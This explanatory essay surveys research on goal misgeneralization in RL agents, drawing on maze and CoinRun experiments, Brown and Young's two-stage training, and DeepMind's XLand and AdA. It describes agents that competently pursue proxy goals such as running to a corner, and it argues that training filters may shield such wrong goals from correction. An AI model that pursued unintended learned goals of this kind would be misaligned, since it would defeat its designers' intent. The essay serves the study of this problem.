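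The level generator must also be able to produce distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse but not the cheese, so neither PLR nor ACCEL trained an agent on a distinguishing level when α was 0. In a further experiment, ACCEL's edits could also put the cheese anywhere. ACCEL then filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization even when α was 0.

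A designer who writes an edit that moves the cheese must already have thought of moving it, but needn't suspect that the agent will learn to go to the corner, or know which of a hundred variable features matters. The designer only needs to let as many features vary as possible and leave the search to the adversary. Shah and colleagues' worry about anticipating every relevant kind of variation still applies to features that the generator can't change.

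Designers may also have access to new situations without knowing the correct reward in them. *CoinRun* addresses this case with ACE, the agent that kept learning without reward after the coin had moved. ACE explored 50 of the new levels and compared what it saw with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training. From this it produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin.

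The ACE score given earlier came from a cautious version that pursued the average of the two candidate goals. In another version, a person looked at one typical image for each candidate and chose the right one. After further training on that candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, 16 percentage points above a baseline that always moved right. A single human choice can therefore replace many labeled levels if the right goal is among the candidates. However, this test used one game with two obvious candidates, and the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily test it on a less obvious proxy.

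### When the adversary gets stuck

An agent that can't see the whole level may have some regret that no training can remove. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal on opposite sides. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn earns −1. The agent can only guess, so it averages 0 and has a regret of 1. In a set of ordinary mazes that the agent could learn to solve, the reward and the regret are both at most 0.9. An adversary that always selects the levels with the highest regret will keep choosing the T-mazes, although the agent has nothing more to learn from them.

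On such a mixture, PLR with exact regret trained the agent almost entirely on T-mazes, and the agent did badly in ordinary mazes. In another game, an agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The stakes were ten times as high when it couldn't see which lever was correct, so PLR trained it almost entirely on those levels. The agent then did no better than random guessing, even when it could see the correct lever.

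A wrong goal could survive in the same way. If a mouse runs to the corner in all the ordinary mazes, its regret there is at most 0.9, so the adversary never selects the mazes that would correct its goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend Theorem 2 to agents that can't see everything, but the guarantee weakens by the difference between the unavoidable regret in the adversary's worst levels and in the levels the agent meets later. In this example the difference is 1, more than the whole reward for solving an ordinary maze, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

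Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy called ReMiDi, which trains first on the levels with the highest regret. It then sets those levels aside and repeats the procedure on levels the agent can tell apart from them, while keeping the agent's earlier behavior fixed. In the lever game, the resulting agent always pulled the correct lever when it could see which one was correct. The researchers designed their games to have a lot of unavoidable regret, and they note that such regret hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They expect it to matter more as environments become more complex and estimates of regret improve.

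### What this means for broader training

As in CoinRun, extra levels can improve an agent's skill without affecting its goal, and they can also dilute the levels that would correct that goal. Suppose a designer has 100,000 mazes, including 2,000 with the cheese away from the corner, and adds 9.9 million new mazes with the cheese always in the corner. The agent will probably get better at finding its way. But the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere has fallen from 2% to 0.02%, so an agent that runs to the corner now loses only a hundredth as much reward on average. Broadening training this way could widen the gap between skills and goals. If the cheese's position also varied in the new mazes, the same number of levels would improve both the agent's skill and its goal.

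The levels also have to separate the intended goal from each proxy the agent might learn. A single maze with white cheese in the middle and a yellow gem in the corner separates the goal of reaching the cheese from both "go to the corner" and "go to yellow things". Varying many features independently produces levels like this, and an adversary can search among them for those with high regret without needing a list of proxies.

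When an agent is given its goal as an instruction, whether a level separates the goal from its proxy also depends on the instruction. A maze with the cheese in the middle and a key by the door can show whether the agent goes to the corner when told to "reach the cheese", but not whether it goes to the door when told to "reach the key". If each instruction always comes with the same kind of level, a million tasks may contain few informative combinations of instruction and level. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends environment design to pairs of tasks and levels, so an adversary could in principle search for informative combinations.

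## Which of several possible goals does an agent learn, and how far does it carry?

Designers can't vary everything in training, so several goals will usually fit the reward about equally well. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post by two people at an AI summer school, conjectures that an agent usually learns the simplest of these. A simple goal fixes fewer of a network's weights, so more weight settings produce it and training is more likely to find one. A commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more.

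Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, found some support for both ideas. They trained a mouse in an open grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later it still headed for the top left, but passed through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Stopping training early would have produced a mouse that went to the corner, even though about two thirds of the episodes could have corrected it from the beginning.

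Elliott and colleagues explain this order with an idealized learner that trades regret against complexity. Suppose a simple policy has δG more regret than a better policy, which is more complex by δλ. The idealized learner favors the simple policy until it has seen about n\* episodes, where

n\* / log n\* = δλ / δG

If the simple policy loses reward only in distinguishing levels, making those levels ten times rarer cuts δG to a tenth and raises n\* more than tenfold. This fits the dish game, where longer training gradually overcame the proxy. But how closely real training follows the idealized learner is still an open question.

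An agent's goal may also depend on what its designers rewarded earlier. Brown and Young trained agents to seek one object and then another, and measured what they pursued afterward.

### Two stages of training

Brown and Young used 8 × 8 mazes in which each cell had a 20% chance of being a wall. In the simplest training, each maze contained one object, such as a red cross, in a random place. The agent saw an image of the maze and received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. The object could have one of three colors (red, blue or black) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring), so there were 12 possible goals.

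They trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. Then they copied every agent eight times and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. This gave 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents, and the main analysis covers all 108. For the model described below, they added 190 agents whose training included a distractor, a second object that gave no reward.

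All 298 agents then faced pairs of objects drawn from a set of 24. The set included green objects and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, that had never been goals. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs, for a total of 27,600 test episodes.

The training reward doesn't determine what an agent should do in most of these mazes. A designer who rewards only red crosses hasn't decided whether a blue cross is a better substitute than a red ring. The experiment therefore measures how a goal extends to new objects, not how often it extends incorrectly. The experiment is also an easy test of skill, because the test mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes.

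### Preferences over unfamiliar objects

An agent might have behaved erratically when it saw two unfamiliar objects. It might, for example, have preferred a red ring to a blue cross, the blue cross to a black plus, and the black plus to the red ring. Brown and Young checked for this with Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Each object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

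1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

These 24 scores have to account for an agent's choices in all 276 pairs. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach first more often in the remaining quarter. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the agents had largely coherent preferences over objects they had never had to choose between.

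Coherence is a modest standard, though, since an agent that simply noticed some objects more easily than others would also meet it. Some arrivals must also have been accidental. In the smaller mazes that Ramanauskas and Şimşek used, agents heading for a visible line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time.

Most agents also ignored most objects. Brown and Young set the score for reaching nothing at zero, and the average object scored below zero. The agents could probably still get around walls, since they had learned to cross such mazes. They may have failed to detect the object, or detected it but had no tendency to approach it, and we can't tell which from the scores.

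### Shape, color and chance

Shape usually influenced the agents more than color, but this depended on the object they were trained on. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. The reward functions differed only in the object, and both agents' goals extended to new objects, but the first agent's did so mainly by shape and the second's mainly by color. If the designer cared about red, only the second agent's preferences would be close to the intended ones.

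Across the one-stage agents, the cross shape had the strongest influence and black the weakest. The walls were also black, which may be why agents trained on black objects relied on shape instead of color.

Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite, a preference for color, in the mouse that chose a yellow gem over a red line. But much of that preference apparently arose because yellow occupies two color channels, while red, blue and green occupy one each in Brown and Young's mazes. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to their use of a convolutional network, a type that other researchers had already found to favor shape when classifying images. The mouse's network was convolutional too, so even among convolutional networks the result depends on the details of the images and the training.

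The goal an agent learns can also depend on the random seed used in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, each with a different seed, and exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Brown and Young used a single seed for each agent, so an individual agent, such as the one trained on a red diamond, could be unusual. Their averages over many agents are more reliable.

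### Early goals persist

An agent trained in two stages can keep preferences from the first stage even after the second rewards something else. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. To see whether this was typical, Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal had a certain feature, such as blue, with agents whose training differed only in that feature. The feature scored much higher in the first group, although the second stage hadn't rewarded it.

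An existing preference can also hinder learning a new one. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It already approached red things, so it could earn reward in the second stage without learning much about crosses. The same pattern held on average for pairs of goals that shared a feature. Reversing their order could change the agent's final preferences significantly, but order made little difference when the goals shared no feature.

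Other researchers had already found that early training can have lasting effects. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that overfit their first experiences so badly that they can't learn properly from later ones. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that later work has moved away from early overfitting toward measurable causes in the network, such as neurons that stop responding. Brown and Young consider their results consistent with this research, but their agents could still learn. Reward often dropped when the goal changed, but it recovered quickly, and for some pairs of goals it didn't drop at all.

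A simpler explanation for the persistence is that the second stage didn't penalize the old goal. Without distractors, none of its mazes were distinguishing levels for the old goal and the new one. If a maze contains only a red ring, an agent loses no reward by also being disposed to approach blue diamonds. Early goals might matter in the same way for other agents that train in stages, such as DeepMind's XLand agents, which trained in successive generations.

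### A model with ten numbers

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change w.

An object is a list φ of ten entries, one for each of the four colors and six shapes, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others. Its value is

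v = φ · Sw

where S is a matrix, shared by all agents, that controls how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects the others. If a maze contains objects a and b, the predicted probability that the agent reaches a first is

exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

For a training stage with a single object, let p be the probability of reaching it, which is exp(v)/(1 + exp(v)). The simulation adjusts w to increase

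J = p + τh(p)

where h(p) is the entropy of p, which is largest when p is one half. Without the entropy term, v would keep growing forever. With it, the derivative of J with respect to p is 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p), which equals 1 − τv. Learning therefore stops when the object's value reaches 1/τ, the target value.

Every update changes w in the same direction, Sᵀφ, so one formula gives the result of the whole stage:

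w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The numerator is the amount by which the object's value falls short of the target. Geometrically, the formula projects the old weights onto the set of weights that give the object its target value, which makes the smallest change needed to reach that value. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) describes fitting a linear model to one task after another as a series of projections of the same kind.

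### A red cross, then a red ring

If S is the identity matrix, each feature affects only itself. With a target value of 4 and all weights starting at 0, a red cross starts with a value of 0, so training adds 4, divided equally between red and cross. A red ring then has a value of 2 because it is red, so training on it adds only 2 more, divided equally between red and ring.

| The model's arithmetic, not a measured result | Start | After the red cross | After the red ring |
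|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Cross | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ring | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value of a red cross | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Value of a red ring | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The old goal ends up with a higher value than the new one, although the agent trained on the new one last. Cross keeps its weight because the second stage never involves it, and the red cross also gains from the increase in red's weight. Ring reaches only 1, whereas training on a red ring from the start would have given it 2. In a maze with both objects, the formula gives a 73% chance that the agent reaches the red cross before the red ring.

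The fitted target value is about 1.43, much lower than 4, and the fitted S isn't the identity. But the formula gives the same ranking with the fitted numbers, about 2.2 for the red cross and 1.4 for the red ring. If the agent trains on the ring first, the cross shape ends with a value of about 0.4 instead of 1.2, which is consistent with the order effect in the real agents. These values are still calculated rather than observed. Brown and Young measured how much features persist by averaging over many objects, so we can't tell from their averages how often a two-stage agent chose its exact old goal over its new one. Their data are public, so someone could count those choices.

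In the model, a designer could correct the old preference by leaving a red cross in the second-stage mazes as a distractor. The red crosses make these mazes distinguishing levels, since an agent that visits the cross first wastes steps. If S is the identity, each update would then raise the preference for ring, lower the preference for cross, and change the preference for red only in proportion to the chance of reaching neither object. Training would end when the agent reached the ring in 98% of episodes.

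### How well the model predicts real agents

Brown and Young compared the model with simpler alternatives, using the average KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| All three outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |
| Uses only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| Uses both stages but ignores their order | 0.153 |
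| Full model | 0.151 |
| Best possible if values are sums over features | 0.125 |
| Best possible with a separate value for each object | 0.092 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, which is further evidence that early goals persist. Ignoring the order hardly matters on average, partly because order can't matter for one-stage agents and seems to matter little for goals that have nothing in common. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to one-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage agents, its error was 0.185, compared with 0.202 for the version that ignores order and 0.378 for equal probabilities. Its accuracy on a kind of agent it wasn't fitted to is good evidence that preferences develop in a regular way.

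The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape. The last two rows of the table show that a separate value for each object can fit the data better, so some agents probably responded to particular combinations, such as a red cross, in a way that the separate features don't explain. Adding up features may work even less well for a goal such as being honest, which has no obvious list of parts.

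Brown and Young used one network architecture, one training algorithm and small mazes, with at most two stages of training. Their agents received no instructions, and only the objects changed at test. The fitted numbers therefore won't apply to other agents. The projection idea might apply to them, but someone would have to fit the model again and test its predictions.

### Two ways a goal can be tied to its training

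The claim that an agent's goals are tied to its training distribution could mean that the goals stop applying outside it. An agent trained to reach red crosses might then do nothing purposeful in a maze without one. The claim could also mean that the goals extend to new situations, but based on features that happened to matter in training. The agent might then navigate the maze efficiently to a green cross, even though its designers wanted it to look for red things.

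Brown and Young's agents ignored most new objects but consistently pursued some of them, and which ones they pursued was partly predictable from their training. Only the consistent pursuit can be goal misgeneralization. In that case the agents' goals do generalize, and the designers' problem is that the network and the order of training, rather than the designers, determined the direction in which they generalized.

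Training on goals with more distinct colors and shapes moved agents from the first case toward the second, and they pursued more of the test objects. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the designers wanted. An agent that has learned to seek red crosses and then blue rings may be more useful if they wanted it to collect any colored shape, but it has more wrong things to pursue if they wanted only the blue rings.

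## What did XLand show about skills and about goals?

Brown and Young trained each of their agents on one or two goals and gave it no instructions. An agent that receives a new goal in every episode is closer to what Soares has in mind. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents of this kind and tested how many unfamiliar tasks they could handle. The results also provide some evidence about goals, although the team didn't design any of the tests to catch an agent pursuing the wrong goal.

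### Worlds, games and other players

XLand is a simulated 3D playground. A program builds each world from floor tiles of different heights, joins them with ramps, and scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Up to three players can move around and carry objects. Each has one gadget, which either freezes an object for 5 seconds or makes an object or player disappear for 3 seconds and then reappear at its starting place. A game consists of one goal for each player, and a task combines a game with a world and particular policies for the other players.

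The goals use four relations, "near", "on", "see" and "hold", which can apply to objects, players and colored floors. This gives 212 basic statements, such as "I am holding the purple sphere". A goal can require several statements to be true or false at once, and it can offer up to three alternative ways of satisfying it, called options. If φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 when the j-th requirement of option i is met in state s, and 0 otherwise, the reward is

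r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

Suppose the goal is "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow sphere, or get the black pyramid onto the orange floor". An agent that holds the purple sphere far from the yellow one earns nothing, because the minimum for that option is 0. If the pyramid then slides onto the orange floor, the maximum over the options becomes 1, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the goal is satisfied. An episode lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes, so an agent must reach the goal quickly and keep it satisfied to score well.

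The agent sees a small image from its own viewpoint, some information about its movement and anything it is holding, and its goal. It doesn't see the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

DeepMind's announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), calls the goal a text description, but the network receives a grid of numbers marking which statements must be true or false for each way of meeting the goal. A commenter on the forum post *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* objected that this is not really language, because so little separates the description from the parts of the network that use it. XLand therefore tests whether an agent acts on a precise code, without requiring it to interpret a sentence.

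### Five generations of training

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent much. Before using a proposed task, the training system ran ten episodes with the agent and ten with a policy that acted at random. It kept the task only if

- the agent didn't already score highly too often,
- the agent beat the random policy by some margin often enough, and
- the random policy scored poorly.

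Stooke and colleagues trained five successive populations, or generations, of agents, and gave each agent its own thresholds for this filter. They periodically compared the agents within a population on a separate set of validation tasks. If one agent did at least as well as another on every measure and clearly better overall, they replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and made small random changes to the copy's thresholds. When a generation finished training, its best agent became a teacher for the next generation and joined the pool of other players.

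The first two generations had an unusual reward, |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|, which is 1 whenever the goal changes from unsatisfied to satisfied or back. An agent told to hold the purple sphere earned a reward each time it picked the sphere up or put it down. This was meant to encourage exploration, because under the ordinary reward an agent that might already be in a rewarding state risks losing reward by changing anything. Agents trained without the |rₜ − rₜ₋₁| reward or without the filter could score in far fewer tasks, and agents trained with neither learned nothing useful.

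From the third generation on, agents earned the ordinary reward. Brown and Young found that early goals can persist, but two features of XLand's training discouraged later agents from continuing to undo their goals. First, undoing a goal immediately reduced reward, whereas Brown and Young's second stage rarely penalized the old goal. Second, each new generation imitated its teacher for the first 4 billion steps, but only on steps that followed an unrewarded state, so the third generation could copy how its teacher reached a goal without copying how the teacher undid it. XLand therefore doesn't show what happens to an early goal when later training doesn't discourage it.

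### How far the skills carried

Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps. According to DeepMind, the training covered about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks. The test set paired games and worlds that the agents had never trained on. There were 1,678 pairs, and playing each with seven different sets of other players gave 11,746 tasks. The training system rejected the test games and any versions of them with the colors swapped.

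| Result on the test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| Normalized score, 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalized score, median | 79% | 112% |

Participation is the share of tasks in which the agent earned any reward. The normalized score is the agent's return divided by the return of the best mixture of reference agents in the same game. A 10th percentile of 82% means the final agent got at least 82% of that return in about nine games out of ten, and the median of 112% means it beat the reference mixture in at least half.

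Stooke and colleagues examined the remaining 5% of tasks. Nearly all required the agent to make another player hold something or stand on a particular floor, which can be impossible if the other player doesn't cooperate. In another task, a bug had put the object out of reach. The agent scored in every test task that a person could have solved.

The final agent was also tested on 42 hand-written tasks, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. It scored in 36 of them, with an average return of 585 out of a possible 900. Many of the tasks contained situations that were rare or impossible in training. In one, the agent had to reach a purple pyramid on an upper floor in a world without ramps, although the world generator always connects floors with ramps. The agent moved around as if looking for a ramp and threw objects about. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end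 on the upper floor, and the agent froze it there and walked up.

This might be deliberate tool use, or the agent might have learned to disturb its surroundings whenever it was stuck. Stooke and colleagues mention both explanations. The skill was unreliable at best. The agent never scored in six of the hand-written tasks, one of which has almost the same description as this one, and it also failed when it needed to build several ramps. But even if the agent had only learned to disturb its surroundings, that was a useful habit, and it carried over to a kind of world the agent had never seen.

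Another failure came from changing something that had never varied in training. XLand's generator makes no pits that a player can't climb out of. When Stooke and colleagues put a chasm between the agent and its target, the agent fell in and was stuck for the rest of the episode. The agent's skill failed first, and it seems to have had the right goal until it reached the bottom.

Finally, Stooke and colleagues trained the agent for another 100 million steps on some of the hand-written tasks, one at a time. This took about 30 minutes and is only 0.05% of the training the agent already had. If 900 points counts as perfect, its average score rose from 39% to 77%. New agents that trained on the same tasks for the same time averaged 9% and usually scored nothing. (A later DeepMind agent, AdA, which its Adaptive Agents Team introduced in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023),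 can adapt without such retraining.)

One of these tasks was to lead another player, whose policy was to follow the agent, onto a particular floor. The agent had never managed this before, but after brief retraining it did so consistently. Shah and colleagues count an agent as already having a capability if brief retraining can bring it out, so by their standard this agent had it. But nobody reported that the agent had been pursuing some other goal.

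### Following new combinations of familiar goals

The simplest version of the claim that skills generalize further than goals predicts that an agent in a new situation will skillfully do what it used to do. The XLand agent usually did what its new goal required, which is evidence against that version, at least for agents that receive their goals in a familiar format.

Some of the goals in the held-out games were not new to the agent. A game includes every player's goal, so a test game may be new only because another player has a different goal. For example, Stooke and colleagues kept hide and seek out of training, but they say that the agent had played other games in which its own goal was to see the other player. Training must also have covered many of the other short goals, since goals are built from only 212 basic statements. Longer goals provide better evidence of generalization. There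 are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals with three options of three statements each, so the agent can have seen hardly any of them in training and must have worked out what to do from their parts.

The test worlds also ruled out some crude proxies. Each contained twelve objects, one for every combination of color and shape, so an agent that treated "purple sphere" as "anything purple" would often have gone to the wrong object. The training worlds came from a similar process, so a large share of XLand's training tasks were distinguishing levels for color and shape. The mouse that chose between a yellow gem and a red line was trained without such levels.

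Stooke and colleagues also changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, which never happened in training. They did this in 500 tasks with very simple goals and other players that stood still. The agent did almost exactly as well as an agent whose memory they had wiped at the moment of the change, and it showed no sign of still pursuing the old goal.

This result depends heavily on the network's design. Images go into a memory that receives no information about the goal. A separate goal-attention module then uses the goal to select relevant information from that memory. Stooke and colleagues think this separation is arguably why the agent adapts so easily when its goal changes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that designers can prevent an old goal from persisting in an agent's memory, but weak evidence about agents that mix goals and observations from the start.

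During training, the network also had to predict whether each statement in its current goal was true, and it received the correct answers. This gave it an advantage over an ordinary agent, which has to learn what "near" means from reward alone, even though many meanings may fit. The XLand agent also learned to recognize success. When it had to arrange three cubes in a particular order, it shuffled them for most of a minute and stopped once the order was right, although it couldn't see its reward. Stooke and colleagues could tell from the network's internal activity, with at least 80% accuracy, whether the goal was currently satisfied. Millidge would expect judgment to carry over to new tasks in this way, but he couldn't use the result as evidence about agents that never receive the correct answers during training.

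The XLand results lack a test in which the stated goal and something that used to accompany it lead to different behavior. Such a test could build on a habit that Stooke and colleagues noticed. The agent would tag another player who was holding an object relevant to its goal, whatever that player was trying to do. Tagging makes the player disappear for a few seconds, which is sensible if the player is a rival. In the test, the other player could instead be carrying the black cube to the floor where the agent needs it. An agent pursuing only its stated goal would let the player pass. If the XLand agent tagged the player anyway, it would resemble the agents that kept collecting keys and shields after these had become useless.

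### What participation and normalized scores leave out

An agent participates in a task if it satisfies its goal for at least one of the 900 steps. A fourth-generation and a fifth-generation agent both participated in a hand-written task where they had to keep a sphere from touching the floor at the bottom of a slope, without holding it. The fourth-generation agent, the best of its generation, kept lifting the sphere and dropping it, and earned reward only while the sphere was in the air. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and used its body to stop the sphere from coming back down, often for the rest of the episode.

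The test results show even more clearly that participation barely distinguishes an agent that has learned to keep its goal satisfied from one that has not. The second-generation agent had trained to satisfy its goal and then undo it repeatedly, yet it participated in 91% of the test tasks, only 4 percentage points below the final agent. The normalized scores distinguish the two agents much better. At the 10th percentile, the second-generation agent scored 23% and the final agent scored 82%.

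Normalized scores have a different weakness because they depend on comparisons with other agents. Nobody knows the best possible return in most XLand games, so Stooke and colleagues compared their agent with agents from earlier phases of the same project. Some of these had trained on simpler versions of XLand, and some only on goals with a single statement. If the reference agents and the new agent misunderstand a goal in the same way, the score won't show it.

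| Invented results | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 800 | 800 |
| Best mixture of reference agents | 700 | 100 |
| New agent | 784 | 112 |
| Normalized score | 112% | 112% |
| Share of the best possible return | 98% | 14% |

In game A, all the agents pursue the stated goal well. In game B, they all take the cube to the wrong floor and only occasionally drop it on the right one. The normalized score is the same in both games, so it doesn't reveal the shared failure in game B, whether the cause is a wrong goal or a lack of skill. Stooke and colleagues found that their agent's advantage over the reference agents was greatest for goals with many statements. This may mean that their agent handled complicated goals especially well, or that the reference agents handled them badly.

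There is no evidence that such an error was widespread. The hand-written tasks provide a check that doesn't depend on other agents, and an average of 585 points out of 900 rules out an agent that misunderstands most of its goals, though not one that misunderstands some of them. To test for that, someone would have to record what the agent did in its low-scoring episodes, as in the example of the hundred mazes.

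### The filter may remove the tasks that would correct a wrong goal

Stooke and colleagues introduced their filter to make training efficient, and they don't discuss its effect on wrong goals. What follows is an untested inference from the filter's rules.

In a hypothetical version of XLand, the white floor is nearly always the highest. An agent whose goal is "get the black cube onto the white floor" learns to take the cube to the highest floor. The generator then proposes a task in which the white floor is at the bottom. The agent carries the cube to the top in all ten trial episodes and scores nothing. The filter rejects the task as too hard because the random policy also scores nothing and the agent hasn't done better, although the agent is able to carry a cube downhill.

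If the agent accidentally dropped the cube on the white floor in 2% of episodes, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. At its most lenient setting, the filter accepts a task after one sufficiently good episode, so it would keep fewer than a fifth of these corrective tasks. If it required the agent to beat the random policy in all ten episodes, as in one of Stooke and colleagues' examples, it would keep almost none. A method that chose levels by regret would instead favor these corrective tasks.

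The task of leading another player supports the first part of this argument, that the filter can reject tasks an agent would learn quickly. The agent never scored in this task, so the filter would almost certainly have rejected it. But when Stooke and colleagues turned the filter off and trained the agent on the task, it learned it in half an hour. In this case the agent seems to have lacked a skill, and we don't know whether the filter also kept training from correcting any wrong goals.

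There are reasons to think that the filter didn't protect many wrong goals. An agent starts with no goals and meets each part of the vocabulary in thousands of different combinations, so a misunderstanding that survives in one kind of task may reduce its reward in another. The early reward for changing things also helped, because more tasks would pass the filter for an agent that had scored at least occasionally in most of them. The filter also didn't apply to the validation tasks on which agents competed to be copied. An agent with a wrong goal in a fifth of those tasks would have had a poor score at the 10th percentile and would probably have lost to one without it. This selection is much weaker if the wrong goal affects only 2% or 3% of tasks, or if every agent in the population shares it.

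The final agent succeeded in every solvable test task, so it also had no wrong goal that completely prevented it from scoring. But participation and the 10th percentile would not have revealed a wrong goal that allowed occasional accidental success.

Designers can't simply drop the filter, because doing so cut the 10th-percentile score by about 65%. They could keep a small random sample of the rejected tasks in training, or search the rejected tasks for goal misgeneralization, meaning episodes in which the agent competently achieves the wrong goal.

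### A growing tendency to avoid conflict

One of Stooke and colleagues' experiments tracked something like a preference through training. They saved 13 copies of a fifth-generation agent, at intervals of 10 billion steps, and had each copy play against every copy, including itself. The first player had to get either the purple or the yellow sphere onto the orange floor, while the second had to get the yellow sphere onto the gray floor. The spheres were equally far away, and the players could see all the floors they needed. The first player could avoid competing for the yellow sphere by taking the purple one, but it couldn't see the other player's goal.

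When the copies played against themselves, the later ones avoided conflict more often than the earlier ones, though this didn't necessarily raise their return on the task. Early copies that didn't avoid conflict got lower returns as their opponents became more advanced. None of the copies had trained against each other, so Stooke and colleagues attribute the change to the other tasks the agent trained on.

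If they are right, XLand's training gave the agent a disposition that the stated goal didn't require and that grew stronger as the agent became more capable. The reward left the choice between the spheres open, so the agent's training on other tasks determined it, much as training determined which unfamiliar objects Brown and Young's agents would pursue. A designer who read only the goal would not have predicted it. The disposition was harmless in this game, and arguably welcome.

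However, the experiment has a serious gap because Stooke and colleagues used a single world, where the sphere that nobody else wanted was always purple. An agent that preferred purple things, or the purple sphere's side of the room, would have looked just as peaceful. They could have ruled this out by making the purple sphere the contested one in half of the episodes. They did use 1,000 worlds for a related game based on Chicken, in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. Later copies of the agent cooperated more with themselves and dominated the earliest copies more. But they suggest that cooperation may be easier with a capable partner, in which case the change would reflect skill rather than preference. DeepMind also acknowledged that it is hard to tell what the agents intended, because their behavior often looked accidental even when it was consistent.

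Even a real preference for avoiding conflict wouldn't be goal misgeneralization here, because either sphere satisfied the stated goal and choosing purple didn't lower the agent's score. To count, the preference would have to lower that score. Suppose the uncontested sphere were farther away, so that fetching it took 100 steps longer, and the other player were too slow to interfere. An agent that pursued only its stated goal would take the nearer sphere. If later copies increasingly took the farther one, giving up 100 points to stay out of the other player's way, a learned preference would be overriding the stated goal more as the agent's skills improved.

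## Do agents that adapt within an episode carry a wrong goal into new tasks?

The XLand agents usually got one attempt at each task. AdA, DeepMind's later agent, gets several attempts and improves from one to the next, although its weights stay fixed. An agent like this could in principle find out that it is pursuing the wrong goal and stop. Whether it does depends on what it learned in training about changing what it pursues.

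### Learning with fixed weights

Meta-learning trains an agent across many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, an agent called AdA plays the same task several times in a row. Each attempt is a trial, and the series of trials is an episode. AdA keeps its memory when the task resets between trials. Training rewards AdA for the whole episode, so it can earn more reward by using early trials to find out what works.

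A simple policy chooses an action from the current observation alone. A meta-learned policy chooses it from the whole history of observations o, actions a and rewards r:

π(aₜ | o₀, a₀, r₀, o₁, a₁, r₁, …, oₜ)

The agent receives its past rewards as input, so it can change its target when the old one stops producing reward. A mouse might run to the corner of a maze in its first trial, find no cheese, and look elsewhere in the second, which would make the corner only its first guess.

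But training teaches the mouse to look elsewhere only if looking elsewhere sometimes earns reward. If every training maze had cheese in the corner, a mouse that would keep returning to an empty corner would earn as much in training as one that would look elsewhere. Training therefore may not determine which target an agent pursues or what would make it change targets.

### Hidden rules, stated goals

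AdA's tasks take place in XLand 2.0, which adds "production rules" to the original XLand. When a rule's condition is met, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, those objects disappear and others may appear. AdA often has to trigger several rules in sequence to produce the object named in its goal, while other rules use up objects it needs. A task can hide some or all of the rules, and AdA then has to experiment.

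AdA sees an image, a description of its goal, the visible parts of the rules, and the time and number of trials remaining. It also receives the reward from the previous step, which the first XLand agents couldn't see, so it can tell whether an experiment worked.

AdA is always told its goal, so it never has to infer what its designers wanted. If it has to hold a black cube and there isn't one, it only has to find out how to make one. The goals are also simpler than in the original XLand, since each is a single relation between two things, or its negation. With 12 kinds of object and four relations, there are only several hundred possible goals, so the 500,000 games in the largest training pool must have included nearly all of them. The held-out tasks were new mainly because they combined familiar goals with different rules and worlds.

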